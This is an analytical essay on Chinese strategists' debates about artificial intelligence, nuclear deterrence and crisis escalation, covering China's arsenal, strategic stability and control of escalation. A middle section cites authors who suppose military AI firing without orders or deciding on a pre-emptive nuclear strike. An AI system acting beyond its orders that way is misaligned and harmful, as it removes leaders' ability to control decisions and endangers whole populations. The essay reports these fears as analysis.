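# Chinese Strategists on AI, Escalation and the Survival of China's Nuclear Deterrent

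## China's nuclear force, its strategists and their terms

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and for the next half-century it kept one of the smallest arsenals among the established nuclear powers. Since about 2017, Chinese military officers and civilian scholars have argued over how artificial intelligence will affect that arsenal and any crisis in which Beijing might consider using it. They usually assume the adversary is the United States. Some fear that AI will speed up a conflict until no leader can stop it, or that it will help American sensors find the missiles and submarines that survive by staying hidden. Others expect that leaders will keep control and that enough of the force will survive. Both camps start from the same basic facts about how a small nuclear force deters a large one.

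### Retaliation, hiding and uncertainty

A nuclear force deters an attack if the attacker expects retaliation. Strategists therefore care less about how many weapons a country owns than about how many it could still fire after an enemy struck first. They call the ability to retaliate after such a strike second-strike capability. Survivability is the chance that enough weapons, and the means to command them, would remain after a first strike. A counterforce attack targets the weapons and their command system rather than cities.

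Since 1964 China has promised no first use, meaning that it will fire nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) renewed the promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), from the Arms Control Association, called the white paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years.

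China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first may have exceptions. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimate, that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked their nuclear forces with conventional weapons. This exception matters for the AI debate because better sensors could let conventional missiles destroy nuclear forces, a task that once required nuclear missiles. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that Beijing would probably also consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Kristensen and colleagues, however, see little evidence that the government has moved away from the policy.

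China long kept its nuclear force small, as its early leaders had intended. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) quotes Zhou Enlai, then premier, as saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy a country like West Germany. If threatening a few cities is enough to deter an attack, a few bombs will do, provided that they survive a first strike, but a small force is easier to wipe out.

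In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist explains that China's arsenal in the 1980s was unlikely to survive a nuclear strike, so China relied on "quantitative ambiguity" and did not disclose how many weapons it had. For example, an attacker that had located 20 missiles and was sure of destroying them all could expect to disarm China if it knew that China had exactly 20. If China might have 25, the attacker would have to allow for five more missiles that it had not found and could not confirm until China launched them.

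Ambiguity of this kind works only while the other side's sensors are poor. According to the Brookings essay, as American detection improved, China made its missiles more mobile by putting them on submarines and on mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that carry, raise and fire them. Meanwhile, the United States worked on what strategists call damage limitation by tracking Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, trying to watch mobile launchers from space, and building missile defences.

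Missile defence worries Chinese specialists most because interceptors would face a force already reduced by a first strike. The number of warheads that arrive equals the number at the start, times the share that survives the first strike, times the share that gets past the interceptors. If an attacker destroys nine in ten warheads in a hypothetical force of 200, 20 remain, and a defence that could never have stopped 200 may well stop half of the remaining 20. Every improvement in an attacker's ability to find missiles on the ground therefore makes a modest defence more useful.

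### The force in 2026

According to Zhang, China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues put the figure at about 620 in July 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same total for January 2026, up from around 600 a year earlier, in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook. The US Department of Defense, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), puts the total in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

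All these numbers are outside estimates. Beijing has never published the size of its arsenal or defined the "minimum level" at which it says it keeps its forces. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count only by assuming that China has already produced up to 160 warheads for its newest silos. The force table in their *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) adds up as follows.

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads assigned | What protects it |
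|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 343 | 221 | Numbers, and distance from the coast |
| Intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers | 132 | 188 | Moving and hiding |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers | 300 | about 100 | Moving and hiding |
| Jin-class submarines | 6 boats with 72 missiles | 72 | Hiding at sea |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 | Tunnels at the air base |

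About 19 more warheads are intended for missiles that are still entering service. On these figures, about three-fifths of the assigned warheads belong to vehicles and submarines that survive by staying hidden, which is why Chinese writers take AI-aided search seriously. This share is falling, and it would drop to a little under half if China put one warhead in every new silo and changed nothing else.

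Most of China's silos are new. Since 2020 it has built 320 in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, and it is adding 30 more for older liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains farther south and east. Satellites can see the silos, but an attacker has to use weapons on each one, and the desert fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. It is uncertain how many silos hold missiles. The US Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100, while Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading. The Department counts 550 intercontinental launchers in total, and Kristensen and colleagues count 475.

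The DF-26 missile can fly about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Guam, and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some analysts believe that crews can swap one for the other while the missile is on its launch vehicle. An American officer watching a launcher prepare to fire might not know whether the attack would be nuclear or conventional.

China's ballistic missile submarines are six Jin-class boats based on Hainan Island in the far south. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres. That is too short to reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, but enough to reach its north-west from waters farther north, such as the Bohai Sea. The boats are also noisier than their American and Russian counterparts.

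In peacetime, China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34 warheads. In a crisis, the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, would raise the alert level in stages, and crews would fit warheads to missiles and move launchers to their firing positions. These are sensible precautions for a country that plans only to retaliate, but an enemy might mistake them for preparations to strike first. Launchers are also easier to see on the road than in tunnels.

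China is also building sensors to detect an attack early. It probably had five early warning satellites by early 2025. According to the US Department of Defense, they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can then confirm the track. With such warning, China could attempt what its military calls an early warning counterstrike, a launch before the incoming warheads land.

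### The strategists

Chinese strategists who write about AI and nuclear deterrence work in a fairly small set of institutions. Three belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA): the Academy of Military Sciences, its main research body; the National Defense University, which trains senior officers; and the National University of Defense Technology. The academy published an edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a standard reference on Chinese military thought, in 2013, and the National Defense University published its own editions in 2015, 2017 and 2020. *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, runs shorter and more topical pieces.

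On the civilian side, Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, all have specialists in arms control or international security. Other scholars work at institutes with ties to ministries, such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has links to the Ministry of State Security, and the China Institute of International Studies, which belongs to the Foreign Ministry. Much of the scholarly argument takes place in Chinese-language periodicals like the *Journal of International Security Studies* and *World Economics and Politics*. It is unclear how far any of it reflects official thinking. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that the analyst Tong Zhao believes many top officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy.

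Chinese writing on military AI began to grow rapidly in 2017. In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for using AI in military command, wargaming and equipment. The government's defence white paper of July 2019 described "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019) mainly covered the white paper's nuclear language, which had hardly changed since 2015.

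The more common English translation is "intelligentised warfare", meaning war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. PLA theorists treat it as a third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation (engines and armour) and informatisation (networks and precision weapons). *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su, 2023) is an annotated bibliography on the nuclear side of the subject alone, which already had enough material for one. In the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, the government also listed military AI, missile defence, outer space and cyberspace among the developments that pose new challenges to global strategic stability.

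### Stability as the end, deterrence as the means

Strategic stability is the central term in most of this literature. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, draws on about four dozen Chinese texts, mostly from 2017 to 2022. It selects texts to show the range of opinion, so it is a better guide to what Chinese writers argue about than to how many hold each view. Most of these writers use "strategic stability" much as Western ones do, to mean a condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons.

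Some Chinese scholars use the term more broadly. The Brookings essay describes a holistic school, which it associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, that treats strategic stability as the overall steadiness of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This view is widely influential among academics and diplomats. The technical and military specialists who attend nuclear dialogues mostly prefer the narrower meaning, and they write the most about AI and missiles.

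Chinese writers divide the narrow sense into two parts, arms race stability and crisis stability. Luo Xi of the Academy of Military Sciences writes that arms race stability is high when one country's weapons development "does not easily cause an adversary to expand its own arms". Definitions of crisis stability differ. In the standard Western account, it means that neither side gains by using nuclear weapons early, which depends mostly on whose weapons would survive. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences treat it largely as a matter of management. They wrote in 2019 that crisis stability is high when the two sides can use channels set up in advance to control a crisis, resolve it and return to where they were. Yang Yuan, at the same academy's university, measures it by the risk that a conventional war between two states turns nuclear.

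In Kaufman and Waidelich's reconstruction of Chinese thinking, a state builds capabilities to deter, and it deters to keep relations stable over the long run, not merely to get through the current crisis. Chinese authors do not set out the link in those terms. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, is broader than the English one. Some authors use it only for scaring an adversary out of doing something. Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua, argues that it often covers any use of force to make the other side afraid, including pressure to make it act, and that "coercion" would be a better translation. The word may therefore not mean a purely defensive threat when it appears in a Chinese text.

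China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so its scholars want an asymmetric balance. Neither side could prevent the other from retaliating, which would give both little reason to attack first. Most of the authors Kaufman and Waidelich read think China can have this balance without matching American numbers, and that it has allowed China to keep its policy of no first use. But the balance holds only if the stronger side refrains from undermining the weaker side's second strike, and Washington has never agreed to that. According to the Brookings essay, one American school of thought accepts China's ability to retaliate as a fact of life, while another wants to reduce it as far as technology allows.

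AI matters to this balance in two ways, and Chinese writers disagree about both. If stability depends on leaders having the time and channels to manage a crisis, the question is whether people can still control one when the speed of events depends on machines. If stability depends on each side's confidence in its second strike, the question is whether China's mobile launchers and submarines will survive an enemy that uses AI to look for them. Solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other, since leaders could keep control of a crisis and still lose their missiles, or have a force that is safe from attack and still end up using it unintentionally.

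## The view that AI will push crises beyond human control

Many Chinese scholars, a large share of them at military institutions, expect AI to make a crisis between nuclear powers harder to stop. They worry about a clash at sea or in the air in which machines find targets, choose responses and fire faster than governments can follow. Leaders who wanted a limited confrontation could then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Few of these scholars imagine a computer deciding to start a nuclear war.

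### How common the view is

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare for *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024). Almost every article that dealt with escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control.

According to CSET, the essay draws on a longer study from three months earlier, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). For that study, Bresnick searched the Chinese journal database CNKI for titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon". He read 130 relevant articles in full, then concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using military AI. The "over 50" articles in the essay are probably these 59, although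 he does not say so.

Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation. The National University of Defense Technology appears more often than any other institution. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. These authors work close to the people who would build and use the systems, and they have little to gain from exaggerating the systems' faults, because openly criticising the PLA can hurt their careers.

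Still, the sample leans towards doubters, because an article that saw no obstacles to military AI would not be among the 59 articles. Bresnick also does not say how many articles dealt with escalation, so "almost every" could mean 12 out of 13 or 45 out of 50. He warns that none of this literature is authoritative PLA guidance. He sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its official approach to military crises, which rests on the more confident idea of war situation control.

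An earlier CSET study, from 2020, also found that many Chinese experts feared unintended escalation. The worry has continued beyond the years Bresnick covered. Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), an article on how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States. They argue that it could cause a crisis to escalate to nuclear war. Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, still lists new technology among the strains on the rules that govern nuclear weapons.

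The worried authors in Bresnick's sample repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword", but they still generally favour building AI-enabled weapons because they see them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

### How leaders could lose control

The most common fear is that AI will leave leaders too little time to decide. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting wrote in 2022 that AI-aided intelligence could "compress decision-making time" in a crisis and make unintended escalation more likely (Su's translation). A commander whose software finds a warship or a mobile launcher in seconds may lose the target within the hour. A rival with the same software faces the same problem, so each has a reason to act first. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng had already applied this argument to nuclear weapons in 2019, writing that leaders who must decide within an extremely short time come under more pressure to strike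 first.

Ding and Jiang report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, which works with the American military, used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Faster analysis does not in itself leave leaders with less time, since they could spend the 19 minutes and 40 seconds saved thinking. They lose that time only if the enemy also moves faster, or if their own commanders use it to attack sooner. The mechanism therefore depends on rivalry as much as on computing. It does not depend on China's missiles being vulnerable. Cai and Dai expect second-strike forces to survive, at least for the foreseeable future, but still worry about crises.

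Autonomous systems might also do things that nobody ordered. Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan warned in 2021 that a military AI system may fail to tell a threat from an anomaly in the system. A patrol drone that mistook a sensor fault for an incoming missile could fire on a ship that had not attacked. In a 2022 article on Russian military AI, Wu Xiaoning and two co-authors suggested that a system that identified a chance of eventual superiority might decide on a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A government would first have to give software the means to launch, and Su found that Chinese experts saw no clear sign that any nuclear power planned to do so. In 2022, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu urged the nuclear powers to formally ban nuclear weapons on AI-driven unmanned vehicles, because losing control of them could cause an accidental nuclear war.

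Even a system that stays within its orders may be hard to predict. A neural network learns from examples, so engineers cannot read its rules as they would read ordinary code. Testers often cannot tell why it did something, and they cannot be sure what it will do in conditions they did not test. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin argued in 2020 that this unpredictability would cause more accidents and mistakes, and that it mattered most in nuclear affairs, which depend on reliability and trust.

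Almost no data exist on crises between great powers. Some of the specialists Bresnick read point out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so an AI system trained on them may work differently in battle. But Wu and the two co-authors also doubted that people would believe an instruction that a machine could not explain. If they are right, opacity might sometimes slow a crisis, because officers would stop to check the instructions.

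Cai and Dai add that the other side may misread the intent behind a machine's actions. Governments in a crisis send messages through what their forces do. When a ship turns back or fires across another's bow, the rival reads this as a signal because it assumes that an officer chose to do it. When a drone does the same thing, the rival has to guess whether it was following an order, following its programming or malfunctioning. Ding and Jiang point out that the same drone can scout for a defender or attack for an aggressor, and that even experts struggle to explain a model's decisions. The confusion could occasionally help, because a government that wanted to avoid escalation could treat a hostile act as a malfunction and not retaliate, provided that its public and its generals accepted that explanation.

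Liu Yangyue wrote in 2018 that autonomous weapons could change the costs and benefits of war and "greatly reduce the threshold of war". A government that expects to lose only machines may send them where it would not have sent crews. In autumn 2025, Zhu Qichao, who heads a defence technology think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the heavy use of drones in recent local conflicts was changing the cost-benefit logic of fighting. He did not say that it made wars more likely. The effect on escalation is uncertain, since a side also has less reason to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot.

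In *智能武器*, an article on smart weapons and international power, Huang Zhong (2020) of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies describes how a conflict between drones might lead to nuclear war. He expects a country that is ahead in AI to be more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. He also expects that a country losing an AI-driven war would be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, to regain the initiative locally. In his account, AI increases this temptation because it could make a conventional defeat faster or more complete. That part of the argument would apply to any technology that let one side win a conventional war quickly.

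Competition could make all these faults more likely by pushing armed forces to deploy systems before they are ready. Chen and Zhu argued that a state whose deterrent looks weak will build more dangerous weapons to compensate, and that the resulting arms race forces countries to field unsafe AI. Some of the writers Bresnick reviewed warn that a malfunction in such a system could cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation".

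Chinese accounts of the PLA's own testing give this concern a practical basis. The specialists in Bresnick's longer study say that testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, that trials are expensive and can be unsafe, and that China lacks agreed testing standards. Zhu Qichao, who works at a military institution, told the newspaper that the Chinese military had to adapt to the new technology or be eliminated by history, and that it should take the lead in developing such weapons.

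### Crises that start and grow by themselves

Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun combined several of these fears in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and strategic stability. In their discussion of crisis stability, part of which Su translates, they warn of "automatic crisis outbreak and automatic escalation". A crisis would break out automatically if a machine's action started a confrontation that no government had chosen. It would escalate automatically if machines on both sides kept responding to each other before anyone stepped in.

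The two authors do not treat this as inevitable. They want China to press every country to check the safety and reliability of its own autonomous weapons and to keep their use within limits that people can control. A year later they published another article, on the militarisation of AI in general. Bresnick cites its warning that relying too heavily on AI could lead to inadvertent escalation and to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. Their concern by then included people who could still intervene but had stopped doing so.

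Other military authors expect AI to make crises harder to control. Bresnick quotes experts at the National University of Defense Technology who expect the large-scale military use of AI to "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars linked to the PLA Air Force write that AI systems will "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Both groups assume that crises are already hard to control. Their claim is more modest than Zhang and Du's and easier to defend, because it does not require control to be lost entirely. Other authors in the review go further, describing autonomous systems that push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

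An invented example, not taken from the strategists' writings, shows how a crisis could move faster than its leaders can decide. Two countries each send autonomous armed boats to patrol the waters around a disputed reef. Each system responds to the other's last move, and one exchange takes two minutes. If the leaders on each side need an hour to find out what is happening, consult their advisers and decide, the boats will have had 30 exchanges by then.

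Thirty exchanges can either escalate a confrontation or calm it. If each exchange is 10 per cent more forceful than the one before, the confrontation becomes about 17 times as intense as it was at the start (1.1 to the power of 30). If each is 10 per cent less forceful, it shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original intensity. Greater speed lets a pattern run further before anyone intervenes, but whether it grows or dies away depends on the rules that the two countries gave their boats.

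The permission to fire matters just as much, as a few changes to the rules show.

| Rule for both sides' boats | Exchanges in the first hour | Exchanges that could include shots |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move and fire | 30 | 30 |
| Free to move, but only national leaders can approve fire | 30 | 0 |
| Free to fire, but must stop after three exchanges until leaders confirm | 3 | 3 |
| A duty officer takes 30 seconds to approve each exchange | 24 | 24 |

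Human approval slows a crisis only if the person who gives it has enough time, information and authority to refuse. Keeping the decision to fire with national leaders would prevent the shooting, though the boats could still crowd and threaten each other for an hour. Requiring a duty officer's approval would only lengthen each exchange from two minutes to two and a half, giving the officer half a minute to judge whether the machine is right.

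The pause after three exchanges gives leaders 54 minutes of quiet, but it could easily fail. If only one country builds it in and the other's boats only react, the shooting stops because those boats have nothing to respond to. If the other country programmed its boats to press an advantage, the side that paused could lose boats for most of an hour. Its navy would then have a strong reason to remove the pause before the next crisis, which would be the same competition Chen and Zhu describe, but over rules of engagement.

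### Who gives the order to fire

One obvious objection to this argument is that speed does not escalate a crisis unless machines have the authority to act, because leaders can otherwise ignore what a computer recommends. Chinese military scholars took up the question of machine authority early. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争* (2019), Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, both then at the National University of Defense Technology, reviewed *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. In their reading, the question running through the book is whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines.

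The reply looks strong for nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Su found a seemingly general consensus among Chinese academics, policy experts and some PLA officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that people should make the final decision. If people do keep that control, even Zhang and Du's automatic crisis would stop short of nuclear war unless someone chose to continue it.

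Ding and Jiang offer the fullest Chinese answer to this objection. They accept that Washington has promised to keep a person in every nuclear decision, but they think that person will come to depend on AI. A commander in a nuclear crisis would have very little time and too much information, and would fear that a late decision could be catastrophic. Under that strain, handing part of the judgement to AI would seem sensible.

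Ding and Jiang add that people tend to trust machines too much. Users accept a system's output without question and neglect regular checks. They also assume, often wrongly, that an old system's safeguards have carried over to its replacement. As evidence, the two cite Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. Its operators reportedly said that they did little more than approve its choices and treated its output as if a person had made the decision.

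Ding and Jiang then explain why the system's advice could be wrong in a crisis. Designers have very little data on nuclear crises to train it with. It may not be able to distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one when the same base or missile serves both purposes, as with China's DF-26. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. And if its American designers assume that China is hostile, they argue, the system will learn that assumption and recommend attacks more readily.

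The Lavender case only partly supports the point about over-trust. Its operators were approving strikes in a long bombing campaign, and routine encourages people to stop checking. A decision to launch nuclear weapons would be unprecedented for the leaders involved, and they would have advisers with strong reasons to challenge it. The comparison better fits the lower-ranking officers who watch screens every day and decide which warnings to pass up. Ding and Jiang's account of trusting commanders is also hard to reconcile with the prediction by Wu Xiaolong and co-authors that people will distrust a machine that cannot explain itself. They could both be right if officers are sceptical in peacetime and dependent on the machine in an emergency, but neither article offers evidence from a nuclear command system.

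Ding and Jiang also reach a different conclusion about their own country. They recommend that China use AI to improve its early warning and command systems, partly because this would give leaders more time to decide and reduce the risk of misjudgement. They may well be right, but if AI can give Chinese leaders more time, it can do the same for American ones, so AI in command systems does not necessarily make a crisis less stable. The effect would depend on whether each government used the time it saved to check the warning or to act sooner.

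The reply about authority is weaker below the nuclear level, where most of the scenarios begin. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, and requiring separate approval for every shot could lose the ship. Some of the mechanisms would operate even if a person approved every shot. Governments could still misread a drone's movements, take bigger risks with drones because they carry no crew, or deploy a faulty system in a hurry.

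Leaders could therefore keep full control of their nuclear weapons and still face a decision they never meant to reach. If a fast conventional exchange destroyed several DF-26 launchers, Beijing might have little time to judge whether the United States was trying to disarm it, even though no machine had launched a nuclear weapon. China's diplomatic position does not rule out the kind of weapons that could produce such an exchange. As Su reports, Beijing told the United Nations in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons could have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they always remained under human control. That wording does not settle whether a person must approve each shot.

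## The view that crises can still be controlled

PLA textbooks teach officers that a well-prepared state can control a crisis, choose how far it goes and come out in a better position than before. This view is more hopeful than that of the scholars who fear automatic escalation. Bresnick notes that most of this theory is older than military AI. Chinese arguments for using AI in command give it new support, because leaders who see more and plan faster should be better at judging when to apply pressure and when to stop.

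### Steering a crisis

The PLA's concept of war situation control covers both the approach to a war and the fighting itself. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Sciences, treated control as something an army could prepare for in peacetime. Bresnick cites official guidance from that year stating that measured escalation could help a state reach its political goals. The reasoning is that a small escalation shows resolve and leaves the rival to choose between a larger one and a concession. This works if the rival thinks the dispute is not worth the harm that escalating further would bring, but if each side expects the other to give way, both keep escalating.

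The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020) accepts that a military crisis can get out of control and undo decades of economic growth. But it argues that whether this happens depends on politics, and that the parties "can always find a balance of interests through bargaining". Its examples are the Cuban missile crisis, the Suez crisis and the repeated crises over Taiwan, all of which ended in a new strategic balance.

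These examples support the view less than they appear to. The Suez crisis became a war when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt. The Cuban crisis of 1962 ended in a bargain, but luck played a part. Washington did not know that the Soviet submarines it was chasing near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes.

The university divides crisis control into control of aims, domain, geographical spread, means, intensity and pace. It says officers should keep a dispute in the domain where it began and keep other countries out. They should be careful with blockades and ultimatums, which can corner an opponent, match the strength of a response to its purpose, and slow events down before the crisis comes close to war.

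If threats fail, the PLA National Defense University recommends a moderate amount of real combat to frighten the enemy, on the theory that a small battle can prevent a large one. This works only if the enemy recognises the battle as small, which may be hard if the first targets include radars or missile launchers that it also needs for a bigger war.

The textbook also describes crises as opportunities. Besides stopping a crisis, influencing it or shelving the dispute behind it, a government can use it to do what would be too provocative in normal times. The textbook cites the American stationing of troops in Central Asia and the Middle East after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and China's decision in December 2008 to send warships to escort shipping off Somalia. The Somalia mission carried little risk because no rival power opposed it.

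According to the same chapter, officers may consider raising their aims when a crisis is going well, and should lower or abandon them when it is going badly. This flexibility helps a government back down, but it also makes a deal harder to reach, because an opponent who has watched Beijing's aims grow cannot tell how much further they will go. Still, the university calls crisis management "the art of compromise" and warns that complete victory is rarely possible.

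Several foreign specialists find the same preference in Chinese conduct. In a chapter of Kamphausen's *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (2023), a volume from the National Bureau of Asian Research, Balazs Szanto compares ten crises and concludes that China tends to escalate first and is reluctant to de-escalate in response. Shuxian Luo's chapter covers the 2012 standoff with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. She argues that Beijing escalated because it expected a backlash at home if it held back and few consequences abroad if it escalated. Her account supports the idea that Chinese leaders choose their moves deliberately in a crisis. But the Philippines had far weaker forces than China, so the standoff is limited evidence about whether escalation could be controlled in a fight with the United States.

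### Where the confidence ends

This confidence does not extend to nuclear war. For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, political scientists at American universities, studied Chinese-language writings and interviewed members of China's strategic community. They found widespread doubt that anyone could control escalation after the first use of a nuclear weapon. Chinese experts inferred that leaders would therefore avoid even limited nuclear use and that a war with the United States would probably stay conventional, which is the confidence the title refers to.

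China's plans and weapons fitted these beliefs. Cunningham and Fravel found that China's nuclear doctrine provided only for retaliation, with no clear plan for limited nuclear use, and that its nuclear force had no tactical weapons. They gave three reasons for the Chinese view: Beijing had long kept its nuclear strategy separate from its conventional strategy, the organisations that produced its experts had their own biases, and China could put pressure on an enemy with conventional missiles, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. Cunningham later developed the last reason into a book, *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025).

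Cunningham and Fravel saw two dangers. The first is that a government that does not expect a conventional war to turn nuclear may overlook the ways it could. American experts worried more than Chinese experts about such accidental escalation, but were more hopeful about keeping a nuclear exchange limited. The second danger is that if Washington fired one small weapon at a military target and expected a reply of the same size, Chinese leaders who believed that no limit would hold might see little point in a small reply.

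China has built hundreds of silos since that research, and its experts may have changed their minds. In 2023, David Santoro, who heads the research institute Pacific Forum, wrote that Beijing still believed it could control escalation unless nuclear weapons were used. He thought it unclear whether the buildup would change this view. He also doubted that the PLA understood the risk of keeping nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile at the same base.

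Phillip Saunders and David Logan, in another chapter of Kamphausen's volume, expect a larger Chinese nuclear force to make Beijing less afraid of American nuclear threats and more willing to start a conventional war. If they are right, China would still expect such a war to stay conventional, but it would rely more on the strength of its own arsenal and less on a shared fear of nuclear use. The pessimists' view that AI makes a conventional clash more likely to turn nuclear also challenges the older assumption that shared fear would prevent this.

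### What AI could add

The argument that AI can help control a crisis begins with its ability to process information. During a crisis, a headquarters receives radar tracks, ship positions, intercepted messages and public statements faster than its staff can read them. Software could sort this material and flag contradictory reports, leaving officers more time for the doubtful cases. Chinese texts translated by Su describe awareness of the situation as the "basis and core" of air and space defence, and present military AI as a way around human limits on processing information.

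The PLA National Defense University wants officers to monitor potential crises continuously, spot weak signals early and prepare several plans, including one for the worst case. It also wants them to rehearse with computer simulations and war games. An AI system could run such a game thousands of times with different assumptions and show a commander which plans fail most often. Officers would then know more about the likely results of a small attack before ordering it.

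The Chinese version of this argument leaves the final decision to people. The Party has its own reason to insist on this, because a machine with the power to choose war, like a disobedient general, would weaken its control of the armed forces, which according to the textbook must always serve political needs.

Most of these benefits still lie in the future. In Kamphausen's 2023 volume, Zi Yang of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore found that China had made limited progress in using AI for military decisions. Yang expected wide adoption in the medium term, and AI has improved a great deal since. Yang also predicted that further advances would make civilian and military leaders more confident about taking military action. Better advice could therefore help leaders control a crisis but also make them more willing to risk one.

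A plan that depends on predicting the rival's response at every step becomes less likely to hold as the number of steps grows. This assumes that each prediction has the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance of predicting each response correctly | All 6 correct | All 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 4% |
| 95% | 74% | 21% |
| 99% | 94% | 74% |

An AI system that raised the accuracy of leaders' predictions from 90 to 95 per cent would help a good deal in a crisis of six moves. But if it also sped up the crisis so that it involved 30 moves, leaders would be worse off than with 90 per cent accuracy over six moves.

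No sensible commander would follow a plan for 30 moves without changing it. The university tells officers to revise their plans and to drop an aim they can no longer reach. On this reading, control comes mostly from noticing and correcting mistakes, which requires time between moves. The pessimists expect machines to take that time away. Both camps could be right, since AI may well improve control of a blockade that lasts for weeks but damage it in a missile exchange that lasts for minutes.

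### Calls that nobody answered

Correcting a mistake also requires talking to the other side. The PLA National Defense University tells officers that they should keep communication channels open except in extreme circumstances, and that contact matters more as the danger grows. It recommends hotlines, special envoys and unofficial dialogue.

Beijing has not followed that advice. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held live-fire exercises around the island and suspended several defence talks with Washington, including those between theatre commanders and on safety at sea. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States in early 2023, Chinese officials did not take calls from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary.

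Dangerous encounters continued while the channels were closed. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American reconnaissance aircraft, and in June 2023 a Chinese destroyer nearly hit an American one in the Taiwan Strait. Later that month, Beijing turned down Secretary of State Antony Blinken's proposal for a direct military line. The two militaries resumed contact in late 2023, according to Bresnick.

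American officials and scholars tend to explain the silence as a tactic. Senior US officials told reporters that China wanted to force a change in lawful American operations near its coast. The introduction to Kamphausen's volume adds that Beijing wants those operations to end and sees crisis "guardrails" as a way to make them acceptable. Chinese officials apparently suspect that a hotline would encourage American pilots to fly closer.

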